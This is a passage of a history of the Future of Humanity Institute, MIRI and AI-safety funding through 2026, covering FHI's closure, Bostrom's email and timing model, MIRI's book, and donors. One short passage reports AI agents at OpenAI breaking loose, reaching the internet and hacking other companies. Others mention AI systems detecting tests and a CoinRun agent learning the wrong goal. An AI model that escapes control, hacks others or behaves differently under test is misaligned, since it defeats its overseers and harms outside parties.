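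The pandemic made the delays more serious. Jan Kulveit, a researcher at FHI, had led a project that forecast the spread of COVID-19 and reached 10,000 users a day. He wanted to extend it to the whole world before a second wave, and a donor offered to pay. The university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers, so the expansion never happened.

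FHI asked Open Philanthropy to urge the university's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. According to staff, this went down badly with Oxford.

In 2021 the AI governance team left the university and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Allan Dafoe had started the team in 2017, and it had grown into the largest at FHI. Sandberg says it left to escape the faculty's restrictions. The move saved the team but left FHI much smaller.

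Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created the programme for young research scholars, resigned that August. In a letter to Bostrom, which he shared with staff and some allies, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised him for delegating badly, communicating too little and putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. Someone passed the letter to the faculty. Cotton-Barratt told Ough that he had hoped the letter would help FHI improve. Bostrom thought it was well meant but said that it "set us back administratively by about a year".

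By June 2022 FHI had no more staff than in 2017. Tanya Singh, who had run much of its administration and at times worked 21 or 22 hours a day, left that month. The faculty lent a part-time administrator, who covered a fraction of her hours. The institute also lost the ability to update its website that year.

### Bostrom's 1996 email

On 9 January 2023 Sandberg posted a document on Twitter in which Bostrom published an old email he had sent to the Extropian mailing list and apologised for it. Émile Torres had found the email, and Bostrom had learned that Torres was likely to publish it.

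Bostrom was 23 when he wrote it, during a discussion of offensive ways of communicating. He said he liked blunt statements, and the more repugnant the better, provided they were correct. As an example, he wrote in deliberately insulting words that black people were less intelligent than white people, and added that he thought this was true. He denied that this meant he disliked black people or thought it right to treat them badly. He said most people would hear the statement as an expression of hatred, which he spelled out using a racist slur. By his own account, he apologised to the list within 24 hours.

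In 2023 he wrote, "I completely repudiate this disgusting email." He called it deeply unfair that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care led to unequal outcomes, sometimes including differences in skills and cognitive capacity. He said that whether genes also contributed to differences between groups was outside his expertise.

The apology brought more criticism. In it, Bostrom rejected the email without saying that the claim behind it was false, and he left open a genetic explanation that racists have long used. Some of FHI's own staff disapproved, and one former member called it "insensitive". Torres and other critics treated the email and the apology as evidence that longtermism was a form of eugenics. The documents are good evidence of what Bostrom believed in 1996 and what he declined to rule out in 2023. They are much weaker evidence about longtermism, which also draws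 heavily on other philosophers, such as Derek Parfit and John Broome, and whose merits depend on its arguments about future people.

The university suspended Bostrom while it investigated, and barred him from contacting colleagues or working for FHI. When his staff asked about the institute's future, the university refused to discuss it with anyone but Bostrom, the director. In August 2023 a university representative told him that it had found that he was not a racist and did not hold racist views, and that it accepted his apology as sincere. He returned to work, but for months nobody had been able to negotiate on behalf of the institute, which was already close to collapse.

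### The last months

The senior staff had considered several solutions. Bostrom could have kept leading research while a chief executive ran the institute, or FHI could have joined an Oxford college or left the university. They also talked to the Faculty of Physics about a transfer and suspected the philosophers of blocking it, though Ough offers no proof. Leaving Oxford was the surest solution, as GovAI had found, but the staff valued their connection with the university.

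In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher, learned in March 2024 that the institute was closing, when a university IT worker asked for his computer back. The institute closed on 16 April. Bostrom told Ough that the news was a relief. He wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020. He later resigned from Oxford, according to The Guardian's *Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher*.

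At a gathering in a pub, Toby Ord said that the institute's death had been "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes.

### Why it closed

Timing rules out one of the common explanations for the freeze, though not for the closure.

| Explanation | Who gives it | Could it explain the 2020 freeze? | Could it explain the 2023 decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility in the faculty | Bostrom, Sandberg, Flynn | Yes | Yes |
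| Poor management at FHI | Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Cotton-Barratt | Yes | Yes |
| Different measures of academic worth | Niel Bowerman | In part | In part |
| Damage to reputation from the email and FTX | Some press coverage, by implication | No, both came later | Perhaps |
| Too little administrative capacity | Oxford, according to Bostrom | Yes | Yes |

Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University* reported that Bostrom complained of a "pressure to conform". Sandberg described "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Every former member of staff Ough interviewed believed that the faculty intended the freeze to stifle FHI's work. In an online discussion of Sandberg's report, Flynn wrote, "FHI died because Oxford killed it." They all saw the effects of the faculty's decisions without attending the meetings where it made them. *The End of the Future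 of Humanity Institute*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, noted that the faculty had never made its reasons public.

Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran FHI's administration in its earlier years, mostly blamed Bostrom. In the same discussion he wrote that "garden variety incompetence" in handling the faculty was probably the biggest single cause. He had repaired some of the relationships with the faculty himself, at least for a time. He also disliked that FHI praised administrators for working punishing hours instead of fixing what made those hours necessary. Bostrom worked mostly at night, spent half of each year with his family in Canada, and by all accounts made little effort with the faculty. Singh said she had knocked on his office door seven or eight times in five years.

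Ó hÉigeartaigh and Flynn disagree less than they seem to, because they worked at FHI at different times. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the relationship could certainly have been mended while he was there, but perhaps not later, when both sides were too angry. Politeness may no longer have helped by the time Flynn was sending his 308 emails.

Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, thought the faculty's "currency" was papers in prestigious journals, while FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world". British universities also receive public money based partly on their published research, so a faculty has practical reasons to want such papers. One participant in the discussion of Sandberg's report remarked that a list of FHI's best-known ideas, which its admirers found astonishing, would look short to an ordinary philosophy faculty for nineteen years' work. But this difference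 had existed since 2005, so it explains the faculty's weak loyalty to FHI better than its decision to act in 2020.

The scandals probably made FHI harder to defend. Some of its staff had travelled to the Bahamas in the summer of 2022, while Sam Bankman-Fried was planning his donations there, and the institute shared a building with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Bostrom says the university told him, when he asked, that the email had nothing to do with the closure. Oxford hasn't contradicted him, though an institution that had just cleared an employee would be unlikely to give any other answer.

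Oxford told Ough only that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close the institute after doing so. According to Bostrom, the university said in private that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI. That is believable, since the institute had plainly become too much for the faculty's administrators, but the university has not explained why it could not use some of FHI's money to hire more of them. Within four months Oxford announced a new Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, promising "big-picture thinking" about AI, so it evidently did not object to the subject itself.

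The evidence for poor management is the strongest, because much of it comes from people who admired FHI and had no wish to excuse Oxford. Sandberg admits that the institute neglected university politics. He compares Oxford to a coral reef where odd fish can thrive, and FHI to a fish that "grew too big for its hole". But poor relations did not oblige the faculty to stop FHI from hiring for three years, and the faculty has never publicly defended that decision.

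### The institute that got on better

The faculty also housed the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which opened in 2018 to study how people can do the most good. GPI employed Will MacAskill and shared a building and some funders with FHI, but it kept hiring while FHI could not. Its first director was Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher. Her successor, the economist Vivalt, wrote in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that she was taking leave from the University of Toronto.

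If the faculty had been hostile to effective altruism or to research on the far future, it would presumably have treated GPI the same way. GPI looked much more like a normal academic department than FHI did. Its staff published in leading philosophy journals, it held 20 academic workshops, and it trained young economists who went on to places such as Stanford, Chicago and MIT. The comparison supports Bowerman and Ó hÉigeartaigh.

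Fitting in evidently made life at Oxford easier for GPI, but it still closed at the end of July 2025, fifteen months after FHI. GPI's website gives no reason, so the cause could have been a shortage of money, a change of plans or trouble with the university.

### Money the institute could not spend

One participant in the discussion of Sandberg's report calculated that FHI had at least £10 million in the bank in 2020. This may be too high, because Open Philanthropy had tied part of its grant to hiring staff. In 2017, £1 million was enough to run FHI for a year, and by 2022 FHI was back to its 2017 size. At 2017 prices, even half of the estimated sum would have lasted five years.

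Among the lessons Sandberg draws is that long-term money with few restrictions is worth more than a big grant. FHI's money from Open Philanthropy was already close to this, since he calls it "generous and unrestricted". The crucial restriction came from the university that hosted FHI. Only the university could employ staff, so the freeze on hiring made the money nearly useless, and the freeze on fundraising hardly mattered.

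Open Philanthropy had little power to help, because the institute depended on Oxford, which was rich enough to do without the donor easily. A charity such as MIRI can lose its donors, but no faculty can stop it from spending the money it already has. For a donor supporting an institute inside a university, the hiring rules deserve as much attention as the size of the grant. The donor could ask for a written promise about how quickly the university will fill posts, or for the right to move unspent money if the institute leaves.

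An independent institute also has to do without a university's prestige. In 2005 hardly anyone would have listened to a few transhumanists working outside a university, and Oxford's name helped them recruit staff and reach ministers. Cotton-Barratt suggested that FHI later brought Oxford more prestige than it had gained from it. By 2020 FHI was famous enough to need the university's name much less, but its staff were still reluctant to give it up.

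### What FHI left behind

Sandberg thinks that FHI did well to work on subjects before they became fashionable and to stay with them for years. He also credits its mixture of disciplines, its members' curiosity about other people's fields, and administrators who understood the research and often joined in. He says the institute neglected university politics, misjudged how its messages would sound to the rest of Oxford, and kept the informal habits of a small group for too long as it grew. He suspects that its members came to share a picture of the future that needed to be challenged more often.

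Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, told Ough that much of FHI's research was of low quality and might even have harmed people's understanding of global risk. She thinks the institute should not have treated dangers such as AI and disease separately, because the same institutions and incentives can produce several of them. For example, factory farming makes new diseases more likely to spread from animals to people, and better masks don't change that. FHI usually replied that a small institute could achieve little by tackling such deep causes. That is a reasonable way to choose what to work on, but it doesn't answer her point about how to estimate the risks.

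Fin Moorhouse, another former scholar, listed concepts he thought FHI deserved much of the credit for. Several are now common in research on AI and global risk.

| Concept | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Information hazard | A danger that comes from spreading true information, such as the recipe for a virus |
| Vulnerable world hypothesis | Some future technology may devastate civilisation by default unless the world learns to coordinate |
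| Crucial consideration | A fact or argument that would overturn a whole plan if people took it into account |
| Moral trade | A bargain between people with different values that each side thinks makes the world better |
| Existential hope | The chance that the future turns out much better than expected |
| Comprehensive AI services | Eric Drexler's proposal that advanced AI may arrive as many specialised services instead of one all-purpose agent |

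FHI also produced a simple argument that natural disasters are not the main threat, which is a strong reason to look for the greatest dangers among the things people make. If asteroids, volcanoes and other natural hazards had a 1 in 20,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year, the chance of surviving the roughly 200,000 years that humans have existed would be (1 − 1/20,000)²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. The true risk is therefore almost certainly lower. Only survivors can make this calculation, so Ord, Andrew Snyder-Beattie and Michael Bonsall also checked their results against the extinction rates of other species.

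The closure statement of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) says that AI companies, government agencies and specialised research centres now study subjects that once barely survived "at the margins of a single philosophy department". Some of the institutions that Haggstrom (2024) names as partly inspired by FHI, such as the Future of Life Institute, had other founders and might well have existed without it.

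GovAI is easier to trace to FHI because it began as an FHI team. It studies what governments and companies should do about advanced AI, including the problem that a safe design does little good if nobody has to adopt it. In 2017 very few people worked on such questions full time. Ough thinks the field would have appeared without FHI, but later and with fewer trained people. That seems right, because governments were bound to take an interest once AI became powerful, and they then needed advisers who had already spent years on the subject.

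## 2023 to 2026: where the founders work now and who pays them

Yudkowsky still works at MIRI and Hanson at George Mason University, as they did in 2000. Bostrom, Sandberg and Toby Ord needed new posts when FHI closed, while Stuart Armstrong had already started a company. The founders also disagree more than they used to. Yudkowsky wants governments to ban superintelligence, while Bostrom has published a mathematical case for building it fairly soon.

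### Bostrom's new institute

Bostrom's new organisation, the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, became a British company in August 2023, before FHI closed and in the same month Oxford told him it accepted his apology for the 1996 email. Macrostrategy is the study of how present actions may affect humanity's long-term future, which is roughly what FHI did. Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae* lists him as the organisation's founder and principal researcher from 2024. *Media resources and contact information*, a page for journalists, lists him as the organisation's director of research and mentions a new book on an undisclosed topic.

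Bostrom can hire researchers at the initiative without a philosophy faculty's permission. The Long-Term Future Fund reportedly gave it $150,000 in January 2025. That would pay one or two researchers for a year, so the initiative probably has other donors, but British companies don't have to name them in their accounts.

### When to build superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will eventually die. He rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette. The paper takes a "person-affecting" view, counting only the interests of people who already exist.

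In the simplest version, people have 40 years left on average. A superintelligence with good goals would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, whose chance of dying in a given year is about 1 in 1,400, so they would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent.

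The choice is rarely between now and never, so Bostrom next asks how long to wait while researchers make the machine safer. Let p₀ be the risk today and r the rate at which safety work reduces it. Let m₀ be the present yearly death rate (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The best time to launch is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or immediately if that comes out below zero. At that moment, another year of safety work would save exactly as much expected life as people would lose by waiting. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, the formula gives these results:

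| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

A long delay is justified only if safety work progresses at a moderate rate. If the work achieves almost nothing, people die while they wait and get little in return, and if it succeeds very quickly, a short delay is enough.

Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. Before anyone has a machine capable of superintelligence, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have it, they can test the real system and use it to help with their own work, so he expects a burst of safety progress that soon slows down. A pause of a few months or years at that point would therefore improve safety far more than the same pause earlier. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".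 In some versions of the model, speeding up the early stage is worthwhile because it brings the useful pause sooner.

He tests the result under different assumptions. People should usually wait longer if they care less about distant years than near ones, and usually wait less if life after superintelligence would also be much better. People who are old, ill or poor have the most to gain from an early launch, so a society that gives extra weight to the worst off should hurry more.

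### What the timing model leaves out

A rule based on average life expectancy can justify terrible outcomes. In a footnote, Bostrom lets the risk mean the expected share of people killed, as well as the chance that everyone dies. A launch that was certain to kill 97 of every 100 people and give the other three 1,400 years each would raise the average from 40 years to 42, so the simple rule would favour it. Bostrom's later versions give less weight to each extra year of a long life, which lowers the risk they allow, but none takes into account whether the people put at risk agreed to it.

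The paper also leaves out everyone not yet born. In 2003 Bostrom argued that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely, because the future might contain so many people. He has not withdrawn that argument, and says he will analyse the question from that perspective in later work. He reaches different conclusions in the two papers because he counts different people in each, so the new one isn't evidence that he now thinks AI is safe.

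Some readers feared that this distinction would get lost. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom admires much about Bostrom but classes *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as "accelerationism", a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, one commenter predicted that people would quote the surgery comparison and forget the assumptions. A commenter who appears to be Bostrom replied that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a sensible view, and that the parts are easier to study one at a time.

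A more practical difficulty is that someone has to be able to stop at the last moment. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, since this needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he admits that current leads are a few months at most. A company that develops AI quickly because its rivals do may also be unable to slow down at the end, as his own 2013 model of an AI race suggested.

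He is more worried about pauses that governments impose. A premature pause might persuade people that the warnings were false. One with an exemption for national security might move the work into the military, and one that stopped software but not chips might end in a sudden leap. A strict global ban might become permanent, or need a police apparatus that outlived its purpose. He gives no probabilities for these outcomes, so they are risks for anyone drafting a ban to guard against, but they don't show that a ban would do more harm than good.

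### MIRI turns to the public

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reached the opposite conclusion. According to MIRI (2025), technical research stopped being its main focus in about 2022, two years after it announced that its secret research programme had largely failed. In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that a temporary pause was not enough, and that governments should shut down all large training runs indefinitely and be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules. Soares became MIRI's president that year and Malo Bourgon its chief executive, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In 2024 MIRI set up a technical governance team, which studies questions such as whether inspectors could monitor the world's AI chips and has drafted an international agreement to halt the AI race.

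MIRI sold the Singularity Summit in 2012 and gave up "movement-building" for mathematics. It has since largely reversed that decision. About seven people, including Yudkowsky and Soares, now work on its communications, and it does only a little alignment research.

Their main product is a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which came out on 16 September 2025 and became a *New York Times* bestseller. It begins by explaining that engineers don't write down a modern AI system's goals. They adjust billions of numbers until the system does well on its training tasks, and nobody can tell from those numbers what goals it has acquired. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such systems as "grown, not crafted" and compare training with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced a species that likes sugar and invented sweeteners with no calories. They think a superintelligence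 would end up with goals just as far from its training, would need the world's resources to achieve them, and would win any fight over those resources.

They therefore want a treaty under which nobody could own more than a set number of advanced AI chips, which the book suggests should be eight, without international monitoring. They don't want to give up superintelligence for ever, and suggest first using genetic technology to produce much more intelligent scientists who might solve the problem.

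### How the book has fared

Whoopi Goldberg, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio all praised the book. Congressman Brad Sherman held it up in the chamber in January 2026, and MIRI reports that several members of Congress said it had affected their thinking. A vote or a bill would be better evidence of the book's influence, because politicians tend to be polite to authors.

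Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk*, complained that the book no longer defends a sudden intelligence explosion but still needs one, because gradual improvement in AI would give people many chances to learn before the final test. William MacAskill doubted the book's comparison of AI development to evolution. Evolution had no intentions and couldn't inspect its products, whereas developers can try a system in thousands of situations and retrain it when it misbehaves. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a sufficiently clever system can tell when it is being tested.

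By the book's first anniversary they had new evidence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a LessWrong post that shares the book's title, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, soon got onto the internet, and by July were hacking other companies. OpenAI disclosed this only at the end of July. The incidents make it much harder to argue that training reliably produces systems that do what their makers want. They also fit Collier's objection, because the failures came early and people survived them. They don't show whether the companies learned enough to prevent a worse failure.

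Soares says he has stopped saving for retirement because of his forecast for AI. IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* (2026) reports that he puts the risk of extinction from AI above 50 per cent and thinks it could happen within a decade. His pessimism about ordinary institutions might make it harder to raise money from them, and for a time MIRI didn't know whether its old donors would pay for the new work.

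### Who pays for MIRI

MIRI ran for several years on gifts it received in 2020 and 2021. In 2024 it still had slightly more than two years of reserves and postponed a planned fundraiser (MIRI, 2024). It spent about $7.1 million in 2025 and expected to end the year with $10 million. It planned to spend about $8 million in 2026 and wanted two years of reserves, so it asked the public for $6 million.

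The book could not fill the gap, because MIRI spent far more producing and promoting it than it received, and expects no net income from sales. The 2026 budget included about $3.2 million for outreach, $2.3 million for research (including most of the governance work), and $2.6 million for running the organisation.

MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that more than two-thirds of the money the public gave arrived on or after 25 December. The appeal still fell well short of its target, but two people then gave more than enough to make up the difference.

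| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | $10.0m | 61% |
| An anonymous donor | $2.9m | 18% |
| About 350 donors to the appeal | $1.8m | 11% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, matching the appeal | $1.6m | 10% |

With the $10 million MIRI already had, this would cover more than three years of its planned spending. Moskovitz's gift is larger than any grant Open Philanthropy made to MIRI. His reasons for it are not public, and it is surprising because in 2024 he withdrew from parts of the rationality community, partly to avoid having to answer for them, and few charities take a more controversial position than MIRI.

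MIRI therefore depends on Moskovitz for most of its new money, much as it once depended on Brian Atkins and Peter Thiel. But he has already given the money, so if he changes his mind, MIRI has years to find another donor, which it never had in the 2000s. The small donors matter for a similar reason. More than half of them had never given to MIRI before, so the book or the campaign around it seems to have attracted new supporters. The 155 returning donors still gave 62 per cent of the money.

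### Hanson's doubts

Hanson is still a tenured economist at George Mason and writes *Overcoming Bias*. He put his case against AI doom most clearly in two essays of 2023. He argued that the classic disaster requires an AI to find a way to improve itself that is far better than anyone else's. Its owners must fail to notice, its goals must change drastically as it grows, and it must become powerful enough to defeat everyone else, including all the other AIs. If five such conditions each have a 50 per cent chance, the chance of all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent.

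Yudkowsky's standing objection to this kind of calculation is that the conditions are connected, so once the first is true the others become much more likely, and that a disaster can also happen by routes missing from the list. If the first condition had a 50 per cent chance, and each of the later four had a 90 per cent chance once the ones before it were true, the combined probability would be 0.5 × 0.9⁴, or 33 per cent. The two men still disagree, as they did in 2008, about whether one machine can get far ahead.

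Hanson also argues that AIs are a new kind of descendant, and that every generation's descendants come to hold values that would have appalled their ancestors. On this view, people who want to stop AI are really afraid of change, and would have had the same reason to stop their own grandchildren. The comparison is weakest in the most dangerous case, where AIs kill people. Children usually take over after their parents die, and few parents would accept a change in values if it involved being killed. Hanson worries more about falling birth rates, which he expects to shrink the world economy and slow innovation.

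### Sandberg, Ord, Armstrong and Drexler

Anders Sandberg moved back to Stockholm to work at the Institute for Futures Studies, a research foundation funded by the Swedish government and research grants. In September 2026 he was a guest on the Swedish computer security podcast IT-säkerhetspodden, in the episode *Anders Sandberg om allt du behöver veta om AI 2026* (2026). The host introduced him as someone who sees the problems of AI as solvable and the future as full of potential.

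He also argued that people think about the future through stock images. When AI is mentioned, everybody pictures the metal skeleton from *The Terminator*, which is a poor description of the danger. He noticed that people who are tired of the skeleton now use the female robot from *Ex Machina*, who is physically weaker and more mysterious. His host pointed out that the AI systems that people use have no bodies.

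Toby Ord moved to the AI Governance Initiative at the Oxford Martin School, so the school that gave FHI its first money now houses one of its best-known members. In his 2020 book *The Precipice* he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at about one in ten. He argued there that humanity should first make itself safe and only then decide, without hurry, what to do with its future. His recent work is more technical. In 2025 he examined how often AI agents finish tasks of different lengths, and found that the data roughly fit a constant chance of failure for every minute of work:

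P(success) = 0.5^(t/T),

where t is the length of the task and T is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If T is ten hours, the agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about three hours, but 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of under nine minutes. So an agent may be impressive long before anyone can rely on it, which matters to a government that has to decide when to act.

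In February 2022, Armstrong announced that he and Rebecca Gorman were founding a company in Oxford called Aligned AI. It works on a problem researchers have demonstrated in a simple video game called CoinRun. They trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the program ran past it to the right-hand wall, because "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward during training. Armstrong wants machines to notice when their training fits several goals, and to work out or ask which one people meant. As a start-up, Aligned AI needs investors or customers who will pay for this before any catastrophe. He believes the same fault also spoils ordinary products, which would make such people easier to find.

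Eric Drexler writes a newsletter, *AI Prospects*. He still expects advanced AI to come as many services instead of one agent, and he hopes the resulting wealth will give rival countries more to gain from cooperating than from fighting.

### From applicant to grantmaker, and from institute to laboratory

Luke Muehlhauser answered Holden Karnofsky's criticism of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) in the spring of 2012. In 2015 he left MIRI to work for Karnofsky at GiveWell, where Open Philanthropy was taking shape, and he later led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance. He knew from experience what a small charity lacks, but he also knew many of the applicants, which has always been a problem in this field.

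Others work at AI companies. Shane Legg has stayed at DeepMind, which he co-founded. Google has paid him since it bought the company in 2014, and he is now DeepMind's chief AGI scientist. In 2023 he repeated his earlier forecast of a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, and signed a public statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Allan Dafoe, who had built FHI's governance team, joined DeepMind in 2021 and came to direct its work on frontier safety and governance. In 2019 he had published a paper with Bostrom and Carrick Flynn on what good policy for superintelligence would require. At DeepMind he could try to put some of the paper's ideas into practice, within the limits Google set.

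Jan Leike worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and then at DeepMind before joining OpenAI in 2021 to lead its alignment research. In 2023 OpenAI promised his team a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far, to work out within four years how to control systems much more intelligent than people. Leike resigned in May 2024, writing that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety at OpenAI had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Within weeks he joined Anthropic to do similar work. He could leave OpenAI on principle without much personal risk because another company wanted him. But his research needs the most capable models, so nearly all his possible employers are AI companies.

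### Do their opinions follow their income?

Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that effective altruism has grown too close to AI companies, and too willing to hand the future to AI, to lead any resistance to those companies. The people in this history are a small sample for testing whether someone's employer predicts their views. The table leaves out Drexler, whose present income is unclear, and Muehlhauser, whose job is to fund other people's work.

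| Person | Who pays | Position on the pace of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | MIRI's donors | Stop, by treaty |
| Soares | MIRI's donors | Stop, by treaty |
| Bostrom | His own institute's donors | For people now alive, go fast and pause briefly near the end |
| Ord | A university | Make humanity safe first; there is no hurry |
| Hanson | A university | Continue |
| Sandberg | A state-supported institute | Continue; the problems are solvable |
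| Armstrong | His own company | Continue, and fix how machines learn goals |
| Legg | Google | Continue, with safety research |
| Dafoe | Google | Continue, with safety research and rules |
| Leike | Anthropic | Continue, and use AI to help align AI |

None of the three people on the list who work for leading AI companies wants to stop. This is only weak evidence that their jobs influence their opinions, because just two of the ten people on the list want to stop. If those two were picked at random, there would be a 47 per cent chance (7/10 × 6/9) that neither worked for a leading AI company.

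The dates suggest that funders did not simply buy the founders' opinions. Hanson doubted the intelligence explosion in 1998, before he had tenure, and Yudkowsky decided not to write an AI in 2002, while his patrons were paying him to work towards one. Legg already favoured building human-level AI when he helped found DeepMind in 2010, four years before Google paid him anything. In these cases the opinion came first, and the money came from people who could accept it. Money still has a good deal of influence, because it determines who can afford to work on a question full time and with what equipment. Nobody can train a frontier model on a charity's budget, so anyone who thinks that safety research requires one will probably end up working for a company that sells such models.

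## 2025 to 2026: money from AI company shares

Everyone working on AI safety spent a total of about $9 million in 2017, while in July 2026 one newly founded research group announced a grant of $160 million. Donors have become more generous partly because they expect much more money soon from shares in the companies whose products the field is trying to make safe. In early December 2026, most of that money was still in shares that the owners could not sell or had not decided how to use.

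### How much money, and how many people

| Year | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $9m | Spending in the AI safety field, by the Centre for Effective Altruism |
| 2019 | $40m | Effective altruist money, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours |
| 2020 | $10m to $50m | Spending to reduce risks from AI, by Toby Ord |
| 2023 | $80m | Grants from Open Philanthropy, SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund |
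| 2023 | $123m | The same grants, plus company safety teams and university research |
| 2026 | About $600m | Sums that five large private funders have announced |

These figures can't be plotted as a single line, because no two of them measure quite the same thing. The larger 2023 figure includes a guess of about $32 million for safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Conjecture. The guess assumes that the four teams had between 25 and 95 people altogether and that each person cost about twice their salary, so ten researchers at OpenAI would count as about $6 million. It leaves out most of the cost of the computers they used.

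Annual totals also depend on how multi-year grants are counted. Open Philanthropy's five-year grant to Stuart Russell's centre can count in full in 2021 or be split equally across the five years. Most estimates leave out the £100 million that Britain announced for its AI taskforce in 2023, which was more than the three main private funds gave that year. The American National Science Foundation promised $20 million for AI safety over two years, but $5 million of this came from Open Philanthropy, so adding the two funders' totals counts that $5 million twice.

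The 2026 figure is the roughest. It combines the $160 million grant with $177 million that Longview Philanthropy directed in six months, about $130 million from the OpenAI Foundation, up to $100 million from the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic, and about $30 million from Jaan Tallinn's SFF. It omits most of Coefficient Giving's other grants, but includes some money for other causes and $52 million that depends on conditions. Spending has clearly grown several times over since 2023, though the exact multiple is unknown.

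Estimates of how many people work on AI safety depend just as much on definitions. Stephen McAleese, who has tracked the field's growth, counted about 400 people working full time on AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, roughly 600 of them in technical research. More than 200 people list "AI safety" as an interest on Google Scholar, but some of them study self-driving cars or medical software. Company staff are the hardest to classify, because making a chatbot follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and also helps it sell.

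### The funders in 2026

| Funder | Where its money comes from | AI safety giving |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | On course to more than double in 2026 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Rich donors whom it advises | $177m in the first half of 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | About $130m in grants by mid-2026 |
| Macroscopic | Its own investments | Up to $100m in 2026, including other causes |
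| SFF | Jaan Tallinn | $20m to $40m planned for 2026 |
| British government | Taxpayers | £100m announced in 2023 |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is still by far the largest funder of AI safety. It had spent about $336 million on the subject by the end of 2024, and the equivalent of about 70 of its 180 staff now work on it. Longview, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, mostly advises other donors on where to give. Its running total for AI was $89 million at the end of 2025 and had tripled by June 2026.

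OpenAI began as the nonprofit that is now the OpenAI Foundation. When the company restructured in October 2025, the foundation kept control of it and received about 26 per cent of the shares, then worth some $130 billion. The foundation plans to give away $1 billion in 2026 across all its causes, which include medical research and the economic effects of AI. Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, runs its programme on "AI resilience", which covers the safety of AI models along with biological threats, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. The foundation could soon give more than any other funder of AI safety, but almost all its wealth depends on OpenAI.

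All the large private funders except the OpenAI Foundation have supported AI safety for years. Growing public interest in AI has brought in few rich new donors.

Britain's taskforce became the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government and leads an international research fund called the Alignment Project. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million for that fund, to support research that can be done outside the leading laboratories. Letting a public body choose the recipients gives OpenAI less influence over them than direct grants would.

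In the 2000s the field had founders who could not find donors, but money may no longer be its scarcest resource. In *Project Tailwind*, Coefficient Giving appeals for people to start ambitious AI safety organisations to work on problems that it says no one owns.

### Resolution and FHI

The $160 million went to Resolution, a nonprofit that started in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Its founder, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and had been chief scientist of the AI Security Institute. In 2018 he, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge, hoping that it would be easier to expose a false argument than to invent one that nobody could expose.

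Resolution says it will try to reach much higher confidence that an AI system is aligned, or else find evidence of why this is hard. The basic grant is $108 million. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution recruits and how much computing power it needs. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called the grant "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" (Pirate Wires, 2026).

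FHI's known income over its 19 years was about £22 million (roughly $30 million), about two-thirds of it from Open Philanthropy. A few smaller grants not counted here would raise the total slightly. Resolution's grant is more than five times what FHI received in all those years.

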